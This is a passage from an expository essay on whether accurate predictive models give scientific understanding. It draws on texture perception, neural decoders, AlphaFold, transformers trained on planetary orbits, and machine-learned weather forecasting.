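Marr already had doubts, because Julesz had found patterns that people could not tell apart even though their second-order statistics differed. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, under which such a difference is necessary but not sufficient for telling textures apart. But it left open which second-order differences people can see. Marr proposed that the visual system first lists the edges, lines and blobs in an image and then groups them by several processes. He admitted that these processes were messy, with seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical and horizontal arrangements, and that his theory was Type 2 and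 "less attractive" than Julesz's.

### A texture that only shows in fours

In 1978, Julesz and his colleagues described a texture that contradicted the conjecture directly. To make it, colour the top row and the left-hand column of a grid at random. Then fill in the other cells one at a time so that every 2 by 2 block has an even number of black cells. With black as 1 and white as 0, the rule is

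p(c + 1, r + 1) = p(c, r) + p(c + 1, r) + p(c, r + 1) (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means taking the remainder after dividing by two.

Coin tosses produce all 16 patterns of a 2 by 2 block equally often. The rule allows eight of them: all white, all black, and the six with two cells of each colour. Any three cells of the block still show all eight possible combinations equally often, as they would in noise, yet together they determine the colour of the fourth. Any three cells elsewhere in the grid, however far apart, also show all eight combinations equally often, because the smallest group of cells that the rule ties together is the four corners of a rectangle. The even texture and the noise therefore have the same expected statistics up to the third order, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. People easily tell them apart, although according to the conjecture they should look alike.

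Larger groups of cells show why. Under the rule, each row is either a copy of the row above or its negative, with black and white exchanged, so solid patches are more common than in noise. A 2 by 2 block is all one colour a quarter of the time under the rule and an eighth of the time in noise. A 3 by 3 block is all one colour one time in 16 under the rule and one time in 256 in noise.

Yellott later found a flaw in this refutation. The statistics of the even texture match those of noise on average over all the images the rule can produce, but not in any particular image. He proved that the third-order statistics of a finite image determine it completely, except for its position. A third-order version of the conjecture is therefore true only because two different pictures can never share those statistics. In samples of 50 by 50 cells, the even texture and the noise clearly differed even in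 their second-order statistics.

Other textures that lack this flaw still refute the original conjecture. André Gagalowicz had made pairs that people could easily tell apart although their second-order statistics differed by only about 2 per cent, and Yellott constructed pairs whose second-order statistics match exactly. Yellott also compared noise with the odd texture, in which every 2 by 2 block has an odd number of black cells. Samples of 10 by 10 cells look alike at a glance, while samples of 50 by 50 look different, even though the larger samples are closer in their third-order statistics.

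### From textons to hundreds of statistics

Julesz (1981), in *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons*, gave evidence against the obvious repair of adding fourth-order statistics to the list. He applied the even and odd rules to cells two, three or four dots apart instead of to neighbouring cells. People could still tell the even texture from the odd one at two dots but not at three, although the rule tied the four cells together just as strictly.

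In another test he repeated a 4 by 4 patch of dots every eight dots across and down, and filled the gaps with noise. A quarter of the area then repeated exactly, so two dots that were eight apart matched with probability

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625,

against 0.5 in pure noise. When the patch was a random jumble, people could find the repeating area only by inspecting it dot by dot. When the patch contained vertical bars, the area stood out at once, though the difference in second-order statistics was just as large. Julesz concluded that people respond to the density of a few local features, which he called textons. He listed three kinds: colour, elongated blobs of a given width, length and orientation, and the ends of those blobs.

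The texton theory was almost as short as the conjecture, but it was hard to apply outside the laboratory. Malik and Perona (1990) pointed out that such theories typically concerned black-and-white dots or lines and did not directly apply to greyscale images. In a photograph of gravel, for example, someone would first have to decide what counts as the end of a line. Malik and Perona's model worked on any greyscale image, and its predictions agreed well with how easily people distinguished textures.

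According to *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing* (Victor, Conte and Chubb, 2017), many models of the period had a similar form. In these models, each basic mechanism measures some statistic of the image, and people can tell two textures apart if the mechanisms respond differently enough to them. Researchers called these "back-pocket models" because they could pull one out to account for each new result. A model that people can adapt to any result is hard to prove wrong. The models also need many mechanisms. By combining three sets of experiments, Victor and colleagues arrived at a minimum of 15, not counting those for colour, orientation and scale.

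Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, used a much longer list of statistics. Their model passes an image through filters that each respond to detail of one size and orientation, much as cells in the visual cortex do. It then measures properties such as the spread of brightness, how each filter's responses at one place correlate with its responses nearby, and how they correlate with the responses of other filters. A computer can test the list by synthesizing a texture, starting with random noise and adjusting the noise until its statistics match those of a photograph of gravel. If the result looks like gravel, the list has captured what people see in gravel at a glance. Leaving out any class of statistics made the synthesized textures substantially worse.

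The greyscale model uses several hundred statistics, depending on its settings. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), which proposes using the model to study how people read charts, puts the number at about 1,000. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) reports 6,495 statistics for the colour version, about half of them redundant, and 176,640 for a later texture model based on a deep network.

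There is good evidence that the brain uses something like the shorter list. Researchers have made metamers, pairs of physically different images that share these statistics and that people cannot tell apart. In *Representation of naturalistic image structure in the primate visual cortex*, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015) found that neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are relatively insensitive to the statistics that make a texture look natural. According to Victor and colleagues, the important higher-order statistics are extracted mainly in the next area, V2. In *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff*, the list also predicted which distortions people notice in peripheral vision better than other image measures did. But that comparison reduced the list to one score with one weight, so it did not account for the list's complexity.

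A list of several hundred statistics can describe what people are sensitive to without explaining why. Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020) offer a partial explanation in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*. The visual system can take only a limited sample of each scene, so it should devote most of its resources to the statistics that vary most between natural scenes, since a statistic that is the same everywhere provides no information. They measured how much local correlations vary in natural images, using a 66-dimensional space, and predicted from this how easily people would see each kind of correlation in artificial textures. The predictions held in considerable detail. People saw correlations between two points most easily and were not sensitive to correlations beyond the second order.

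Julesz's conjecture is a good approximation for greyscale textures, and there is now a clean theory of why. The same principle had already accounted for people's sensitivity to statistics of black-and-white textures, where the conjecture fails. The theory also has independent support, because its predictions are based on measurements of natural scenes and not on observers' answers. However, it covers only local correlations, and Tesileanu and colleagues themselves identify limits to its predictions.

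### Must a theory be true to give understanding?

Marr saw that Julesz's conjecture could mislead people because it was so clean and fitted so much data. They might start looking for comparisons between pairs of points in later stages of vision. He pointed out that the true explanation might be "quite different in nature even if the theory is very often a correct predictor". If so, someone who believed the conjecture could predict most experiments correctly and still be wrong about how people see textures.

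Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that understanding does not require truth. One of her cases is the decoder, a program that takes recordings from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and uses them to steer a cursor or a robotic arm. An early decoder, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction θᵢ and that its firing rate depends on the intended direction θ as

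rate = b + k cos(θ − θᵢ),

where b and k are constants. The decoder gives each neuron an arrow in its preferred direction, makes the arrow longer the faster the neuron fires, and adds up all the arrows. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires fast and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the cursor should move down and somewhat to the left. Anyone can work this out without a computer, so the model easily meets de Regt's criterion of intelligibility.

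The model is also false, because neurons do not typically follow the cosine rule and their preferred directions are not evenly spread, contrary to what the method assumes. Researchers nevertheless kept using models of this kind for nearly three decades. More recently, a group led by Krishna Shenoy trained a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, to do the same job. It moved the cursor faster and more accurately than the best older decoder in the comparison, but its builders could not describe, even roughly, how the firing of the neurons related to the speed of the intended movement.

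Chirimuuta thinks this trade-off is permanent in the cases she discusses. The networks predict better because they come closer to the complicated function that the neurons compute, and that complexity makes them hard to understand. Even if someone could extract the function from a trained network and write it down, it would have too many terms for anyone to see what followed from it. She expects the trade-off where the target is highly nonlinear and where people need predictions outside controlled experiments, as in medicine. She does not claim that it holds everywhere, since some sciences have models that are both accurate and intelligible.

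She argues that if the false models give more understanding than the accurate ones, understanding cannot depend on having a true account. A complete and true model of the brain would be as bewildering as the brain itself. People have to simplify and distort anything so complicated in order to understand it. She borrows Catherine Elgin's phrase to say that such models can be "true enough" for a purpose.

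Philosophers who disagree call understanding factive, meaning that it rests on true beliefs. Chirimuuta herself raises the resulting objection that a model that is false of the brain cannot give anyone understanding of it. A defender of this view can still explain why the population vector is useful. Much of what people learn from it is true, including that many neurons fire more for some directions than for others and that their combined activity indicates the intended movement. The model's assumption that preferred directions are evenly spread is false, but the resulting bias is compensated for when the decoder runs in real time, perhaps because users see the cursor drift and correct it. On this view, people understand the motor cortex through the true parts of the model and tolerate the false parts because they do little harm.

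Julesz's conjecture is harder for Chirimuuta's side to accommodate. It was at least as easy to use as the population vector and it predicted well, but anyone who relied on it would have expected the even texture to look like noise. She could reply that it gave understanding within its range. But using it safely requires a true belief about where that range ends, and that belief came from experiments, not from the conjecture. The factive view therefore seems better for textures, as long as it allows people to use simplifications they know to be false.

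The trade-off also may not be permanent. Chirimuuta compares the networks with the simple models that neuroscientists have so far. She shows that a network's function would be hard to grasp if someone wrote it out, but she doesn't rule out a shorter theory that predicts as well. Marr's point about failed searches applies here, because the lack of a clean theory of the motor cortex doesn't show that none exists.

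### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Marr chose protein folding as his example, and he thought the most promising work on it at the time was the brute-force simulation of Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel. They modelled the amino acids and the forces on them in some detail and let the simulated chain move until it settled. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had already proposed a clean principle, that most proteins settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. But a chain has so many possible shapes that this principle was little help in predicting a structure.

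A statistical method eventually solved the prediction problem. AlphaFold 2, a deep network from DeepMind, clearly won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported a typical error of about one ångström in the position of the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The network learned from the many structures already known. For each new protein, it takes the amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species. The related sequences contain clues to the shape, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other.

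AlphaFold outputs a set of atomic positions and an estimate of how reliable each part is. It does not output the order in which the parts of the chain come together, how long folding takes, or how often it goes wrong. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) looked for this information in the intermediate structures that AlphaFold 2 and similar programs produce. Those structures predicted the folding pathways seen in experiments less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length, and they were uncorrelated with measured folding rates.

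A network could still have learned which shapes are stable without learning how chains reach them. In *State-of-the-art estimation of protein model accuracy using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) withheld the related sequences and gave AlphaFold candidate structures to assess. Its confidence was a good guide to how close each candidate was to the real structure. They suggested that the network had learned something like an energy function and needed the related sequences mainly to find where to search. If they are right, AlphaFold is a case of what Marr feared, because some of the physics is in the network but hidden among millions of connection strengths.

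More recent tests have had mixed results. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks, which also predict where small molecules attach to a protein. They altered the pocket where an enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version they replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and in another with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. ATP should no longer have bound there, but the networks mostly still placed it in or near the pocket. They had apparently learned where ATP sits in proteins of this family, but not the forces that keep it there.

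On the other side, Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*, presented BioEmu, a network that generates the shapes a protein takes and how common each one is. Its predicted differences in free energy were within about 1 kilocalorie per mole of those from long simulations and laboratory measurements. At body temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of folded to unfolded protein about fivefold, which is good for such a fast method. But BioEmu was trained on physical simulations and measured stabilities as well as structures predicted by AlphaFold. The result suggests that a network can learn some of the physics when given examples of it, but leaves open how much AlphaFold learned from structures alone. BioEmu also gives only the proportions of the different shapes at equilibrium, so its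 users can't tell in what order a chain passes through them as it folds.

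## Predicting planetary orbits with and without Newton's law

Nobody has a short formula for how a protein chain folds, so it is hard to say what AlphaFold would contain if it had learned the physics of folding. Planets are an easier case because astronomers have had both an accurate description of the orbits and the law that produces them since the seventeenth century. Researchers can therefore train a network on orbits alone and check whether it has learned the law. A group that did this in 2025 concluded that its network had not. Later studies dispute the reason, and one disputes the finding itself.

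### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He also found that a planet speeds up as it nears the sun, and that the square of the length of its year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. An astronomer can use these laws to forecast a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and following it forwards. The forecast can stay accurate for years, but the laws don't explain why the path is an ellipse.

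Newton derived the ellipses from a force. In his theory the sun's gravity gives a planet an acceleration of −GM r/|r|³, where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass and r the planet's position measured from the sun. The minus sign means that the acceleration points towards the sun, and its size falls with the square of the distance. Over a short time step, the acceleration is also roughly (next − 2(current) + previous)/(time step)², where the three terms are successive positions. Setting the two expressions equal gives a rule for forecasting:

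next = 2(current) − previous − (time step)² GM r/|r|³.

The first two terms carry the planet onwards in a straight line, and the last pulls it towards the sun.

In a circular orbit with r = 1 and GM = 1, a planet now at (1, 0) was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one time step of 0.2 ago. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, so the forecast is (0.9799, 0.1987), while the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A similar error occurs at each of the 31 or so steps in an orbit, so the computed planet drifts out of place unless the steps are smaller. Errors don't accumulate this way when the forecast follows a fitted ellipse.

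If the sun's mass doubles, GM becomes 2 and the pull becomes 0.08. The same two past positions now lead to (0.9399, 0.1987). Continuing the calculation in smaller steps gives a new ellipse, which brings the planet within about a third of its old distance from the sun and has a year 38 per cent as long. An astronomer who had only the old ellipse would still predict (0.9801, 0.1987), and would have to observe the new orbit before fitting it. In his third law, Kepler treated the ratio of the squared year to the cubed distance as a fixed number. Newton's theory shows that this ratio equals 4π²/GM, so it depends on the sun's mass.

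Real planets also pull on one another, so their paths are not exact ellipses. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law and small irregularities in the path of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet ought to be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

### A network trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made the same advance from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law. A foundation model is a large network trained on one broad prediction task and then adapted to others. Theirs was a transformer with 109 million parameters. Transformers, the type of deep network behind chatbots, predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

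Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each as a sequence of positions a week or six months apart. The sequences contained no masses or velocities. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network chose a bin instead of outputting a number.

On held-out solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A high R² is easier to reach than it looks, because a distant planet barely moves in a week. But the network also beat a forecast that the planet stays where it is, with a mean squared error about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

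To save computing time, Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit in the training data was therefore an exact ellipse, and a network could predict all of them without computing a force. The data contained no irregularities like those in the orbit of Uranus, so training did not reward the network for computing forces.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data fit more than one. For example, most people who see the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) expect (3, 3) next, although infinitely many other curves pass through both. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a learner that understood Newton's mechanics would extrapolate from a planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that together determine its future motion. Their inductive bias probe tests for this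 tendency.

The researchers first chose a random weighted sum of the numbers in the state, such as 0.3 times a position plus 0.8 times a velocity, and calculated it for one point in each of 100 orbits. They then fine-tuned a copy of the network on these 100 examples, training it a little further so that it would output the new quantity. They repeated this with 100 different sets of examples and had each of the 100 altered copies make predictions for the same new orbits.

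Nobody can mark these predictions as simply right or wrong, because 100 examples are compatible with many answers. The probe instead compares how the copies treat pairs of orbits. For two orbits x and x′ it calculates

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m(x) is one copy's prediction for x and the average runs over all the copies. A value of zero means that every copy gave both orbits the same answer. If the copies worked from the state, two orbits in nearly the same state would get nearly the same answer whatever the task, and orbits in very different states would usually get different ones. To see how strong this pattern should be, Vafa and colleagues set the same tasks to an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly.

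The network's pattern was nothing like the oracle's. Copies of the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The network may have done badly because a planet's own mass has no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, and so can't be inferred from the positions. Vafa and colleagues tested this explanation by training another network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions depend on both masses. This network did about as badly, even though they also gave it two labelled points from each test orbit.

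They also ran a version of the probe on networks trained on Othello moves. Li and colleagues had found that such a network represents the board and uses it to choose legal moves. The transformer in the newer study chose legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time, but when fine-tuned on new tasks it tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Both findings can be true, since a network can represent only as much of the board as it needs to choose legal moves. Despite the poor score on the probe, the earlier training helped when the new task was to say whether black or white had more tiles. The transformer trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

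### A different law for each sample

The probe assesses the network's extrapolations overall, but it does not identify what law of gravity, if any, they follow. To find out, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. They first used the planets of our solar system and supplied 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. The network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

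They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula by combining variables with permitted operations, testing each candidate against the data, and repeatedly modifying the best ones. The idea goes back to BACON, a program that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes as looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Given the planets' distances and years, with the earth's set to 1, such a search would arrive at Kepler's third law, that the squared year equals the cubed distance. Both are 3.54 for Mars, and for Jupiter they are 140.7 and 140.9.

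Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues drew five samples of solar systems, and the search returned a different formula for each. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search returned Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to an oracle that received the true state and only averaged the forces from the two most similar labelled examples.

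The oracle's success shows that the search was able to find the law. The strange formulas are weaker evidence about what the network contains, because a search that can use sines, cosines and exponentials will return some formula even when the predictions follow no rule. It is safer to conclude that the fine-tuned network's errors kept the search from finding the inverse-square law than that the network had five laws of its own.

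In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of their answers were also poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, but the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces.

### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random when training starts. At that point, the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than the lists for bins at opposite edges of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's group had released and looked for the weighted sum of the 768 numbers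 that best matched each bin's true coordinate. The best match had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted with the matched coordinates breaks up into four fuzzy clouds.

They argued that such a network cannot work out distances reliably, and so cannot compute an inverse-square force. That may be too quick. The same network predicted positions far more accurately than an R² of 0.86 would suggest, so it must have kept the fine detail in some form that a weighted sum misses, a possibility that Liu and colleagues accept in principle. They did show that the bins make a good map expensive. In small experiments on a point swinging back and forth, the shortfall was close to

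1 − R² = 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where D is the amount of data and V the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with plain coordinates. Vafa's group had found that plain coordinates worked worse, and Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a network forecasts many steps ahead, it uses its own slightly wrong outputs as past positions, and the simulated planet soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors, and it then outperformed the best network with bins.

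It still did not contain a precise version of Newton's force. One appeared only when Liu and colleagues limited how much history the network received. The forecasting rule above needs two past positions, while a transformer normally has hundreds of items to work with. They trained networks on single planets orbiting a sun with GM = 1, at a time step of 0.2, and varied the history from 2 positions to 100. They then probed each network's internal activity, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello, this time for various physical quantities. The probes were linear, so they could use only weighted sums of that activity.

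| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Here, the ellipse's shape includes the lengths of its two axes and an arrow that points from the sun to the planet's closest approach. Liu and colleagues call the network given two positions Newtonian and the one given 100 Keplerian, because the Keplerian network appears to fit an ellipse to the whole record and continue along it.

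The Keplerian network also made smaller errors when it forecast many steps ahead, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to noise. In the circular orbit above, if the speed is estimated from two positions, an error of 0.01 in one of them along the direction of travel changes the estimate by 5 per cent. A planet that starts 5 per cent too fast takes about 18 per cent longer to complete an orbit. With 100 positions, errors of that size largely average out. A researcher who compared the two networks on held-out orbits would therefore choose the less mechanistic one. Chirimuuta expects the most accurate model to be hard to understand when its target is very complicated. Here the target obeys one of the simplest laws in physics, and the less mechanistic network is more accurate because fitting an ellipse makes better use of noisy measurements when nothing disturbs the orbit.

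The models' ranking should change when something disturbs the orbit. If a spacecraft pushes an asteroid onto a new path, two steps later both positions in the short history are on that path, while 98 of the 100 in the long history are still on the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would work better outside its training conditions, but they measured the models' errors on undisturbed orbits.

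Even the Newtonian network has learned only part of Newton's law, though. Every orbit in its training data had GM = 1, so it couldn't have learned how the force depends on the sun's mass. It can't predict what would happen with a sun twice as heavy. To work that out, someone would have to find the force inside the network and double it, already knowing from another source that the force doubles when the sun's mass does.

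### The effect of fine-tuning

Posner and colleagues take Vafa's result to mean that the network never learned the mechanism, so no interpretation method could have extracted it. They call for training to be organised around mechanisms, and the networks with short histories lend this some support, since changing the set-up was enough to bring out the force.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that a network's failure after fine-tuning might be damage done by the test, because fine-tuning alters the network's connections. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared the network before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its deeper layers had lost features that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance from the star, and had come to rely on constants such as mass. When they left the network unaltered and trained only a linear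 probe, the probe's output followed the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, even in systems outside the range of the training data. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the network had learned nothing about the force, but it doesn't show that the network had learned the force precisely. If 0.90 is an ordinary linear correlation, it corresponds to an R² of at most 0.81, which is lower than the R² Liu and colleagues found in the network they called Keplerian.

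Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning taught networks to give accurate values for the gas's energy, even though the original networks had failed to learn how the explosion develops.

Vafa's group can reply that people use foundation models by fine-tuning them. A chemist who fine-tunes a network for a new task on a few hundred measurements gains little from a force law that is lost in the process. That seems right, and it suggests that the probe tests what a network contributes to new tasks. It is a much less reliable test of what the network contained before fine-tuning.

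### From reading off to using

A linear probe avoids the damage, but it can pick up a quantity that the network never uses. For the network with two past positions, there is a good reason to think that it does use the force. Rearranging the forecasting rule gives

GM r/|r|³ = (2(current) − previous − next)/(time step)².

Subtraction gives the force from the two past positions and the correct next one, so the network cannot forecast accurately without in effect computing the force. This also makes the R² of 0.999 less impressive, because a probe can do the same subtraction to get the force from a good one-step forecast.

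There is no similar guarantee that the other network uses its ellipses. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a network may have such a rich set of features that some weighted sum of them will match a quantity that plays no special role in the network. It suggests running the probe in reverse as a check. If a network is organised around the shape of the orbit, the shape should also predict much of the network's activity. With GM fixed at 1, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which every orbit network receives as input. They all therefore have the information needed to compute the force, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.999 reflects how directly a network represents it.

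*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that in networks that generate video, physical information was easiest to read in the middle layers, but disturbing earlier layers changed the video most. The information may still affect the video, since the early layers could establish it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Or the networks may not use it, like those in *The Objective Decides* (2026), which did not use a conserved quantity that could be read from them. Telling these possibilities apart requires a causal test like the one on the Othello network.

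Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to transformers with binned coordinates and trained some of them to report a physical quantity at each step as well as the next position. Learning to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts, even though the part of the model that reported it was not used in forecasting. But they warn that more accurate read-outs of physical quantities, or a better estimate of the acceleration at one moment, do not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. They also tested changes in the star's mass, which Liu's data could not cover. Some of their training methods improved the predicted direction of the force in these tests, though direction is easier to predict than strength because the force points at the star whatever its mass.

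### Knowing the answer in advance

All of these researchers knew Newton's law before they started. Vafa and colleagues had to define the state before they could run their probe, which they count as a limitation. Liu and colleagues tested for ellipses because Kepler had described them, and they acknowledge the same limitation. If a network predicted orbits by a third method that nobody has named, both groups would have found only that what they were looking for was absent.

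MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports the argument for such tests, which is that a model that does well where the truth is known deserves more confidence where it isn't. This argument is stronger for failures than for successes. A method that misses the inverse-square law in clean, simulated data is a poor candidate for finding unknown laws in messy data, but success on orbits may depend partly on choices that only someone who knew the answer would make. Limiting the history to two positions was one such choice. Liu and colleagues took the number two from the form of Newton's equation, though they present the limit as a modest assumption that nature works locally.

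In symbolic regression, the program chooses the formula, but according to *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), the method works best when the relevant variables are available and the search is known to include the expected kind of formula. When Internò and colleagues applied it to a simulated turbulent gas, it gave the energy as about 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. But they had trained the probe on correct energies, and pressure was among the network's inputs.

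*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) goes further and retraces the historical route, using symbolic regression to get from orbital data to Kepler's third law and then to universal gravitation. The researchers gave the program a force to fit, which they calculated from the planets' motions using Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). They correctly point out that this does not presuppose the inverse-square law. It does presuppose the concept of force, and they acknowledge that their method works within the framework of Newtonian mechanics. Kepler had most of the same data but no force values calculated in this way.

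## Forecasting weather with learned models and physical models

Meteorologists have known the equations that govern moving air since the nineteenth century and have computed forecasts from them since the 1950s. In the past few years, networks trained on past weather, with none of these equations built in, have become more accurate than the physical models by most measures. Weather forecasting is a practical version of the orbit experiments because the theory is well established, but the most accurate forecasts often come from a model that doesn't contain it explicitly.

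### Equations on a grid and networks trained on past weather

A physical forecast model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell. It then uses Newton's second law and the conservation of mass and energy to compute how these values change over a short time step. For the wind u, the law is

du/dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × u + g + F,

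where ρ is the density of the air, p the pressure, Ω the earth's rotation, g gravity and F friction. The first term pushes air from high pressure towards low. The second, the Coriolis term, turns moving air to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern. If the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal (hPa), about a thousandth of normal sea-level pressure, over 100 kilometres, air that starts at rest will be moving at about 3 metres per second after an hour. A thermodynamic equation gives the change in temperature as air expands or contracts and as water vapour condenses.

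The German weather model ICON advances its forecast in steps of 36 seconds when its grid cells are 20 kilometres across. Most thunderclouds are smaller than a cell, so the model has to estimate their combined effect from the average conditions in the cell. Meteorologists call such estimates parameterizations and also need them for turbulence and radiation. They rest partly on theory and partly on constants that researchers have tuned to observations.

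A learned model replaces the equations with a deep network N that maps the state of the atmosphere x to its state one step later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

One of the first successful examples, Pangu-Weather, describes the atmosphere with 69 numbers at each of about a million grid points. Its developers trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For a ten-day forecast, the user runs the 24-hour network ten times, using each output as the next input. This takes very little computation. In a comparison by Selz and Craig (2023), a set of three-day forecasts took 16 processor-hours with Pangu-Weather, compared with 2,900 for the physical model ICON at 20 kilometres and 1.3 million at 2.5 kilometres.

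Physical and learned weather models differ only in degree. Physical models contain fitted constants, and learned models depend on physical ones for their data. Learned models are commonly trained on ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by repeatedly correcting a physical model's forecasts with observations. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather made in a similar way.

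### Which kind forecasts better

Forecasting centres usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states, because nobody knows the current weather exactly. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the temperature that occurred, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the score is simply the size of the error.

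*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the ensemble from ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). In three-day forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better than the IFS, and WeatherGen scored 17 per cent better. Both learned models outperformed the IFS at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. But a simple statistical correction of the IFS output improved its score by 14 per cent, so much of the physical model's disadvantage came from errors that were easy to fix.

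Learned models also do well on tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones' forecasts of the track, intensity and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 were, on average, about as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later.

ECMWF runs both a physical model, the IFS, and a learned one, AIFS. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS began issuing operational forecasts in February 2025. An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed on 1 July, to run "side by side" with the IFS (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both systems together on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The timing reflects AIFS's dependence on the IFS. A new version of the IFS changes the analyses from which AIFS starts, which is a distribution shift for the network. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for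 50r1* reports that training AIFS further on prototype analyses from the new version had a clearly positive effect.

### Disturbances with known outcomes

High accuracy could mean that a network has learned how air moves, or only which weather pattern tends to follow which. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried to tell these apart by giving Pangu-Weather artificial disturbances whose effects meteorologists already knew from theory and observation. They added the disturbances to the average atmosphere of a season, x̄, which is smoother than any real day's weather. Left alone, the network would have changed this average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

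x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

With no disturbance, the atmosphere stays at x̄, so any change from x̄ is due to the disturbance. The disturbance is either a change to the starting state or a steady source of heat, f.

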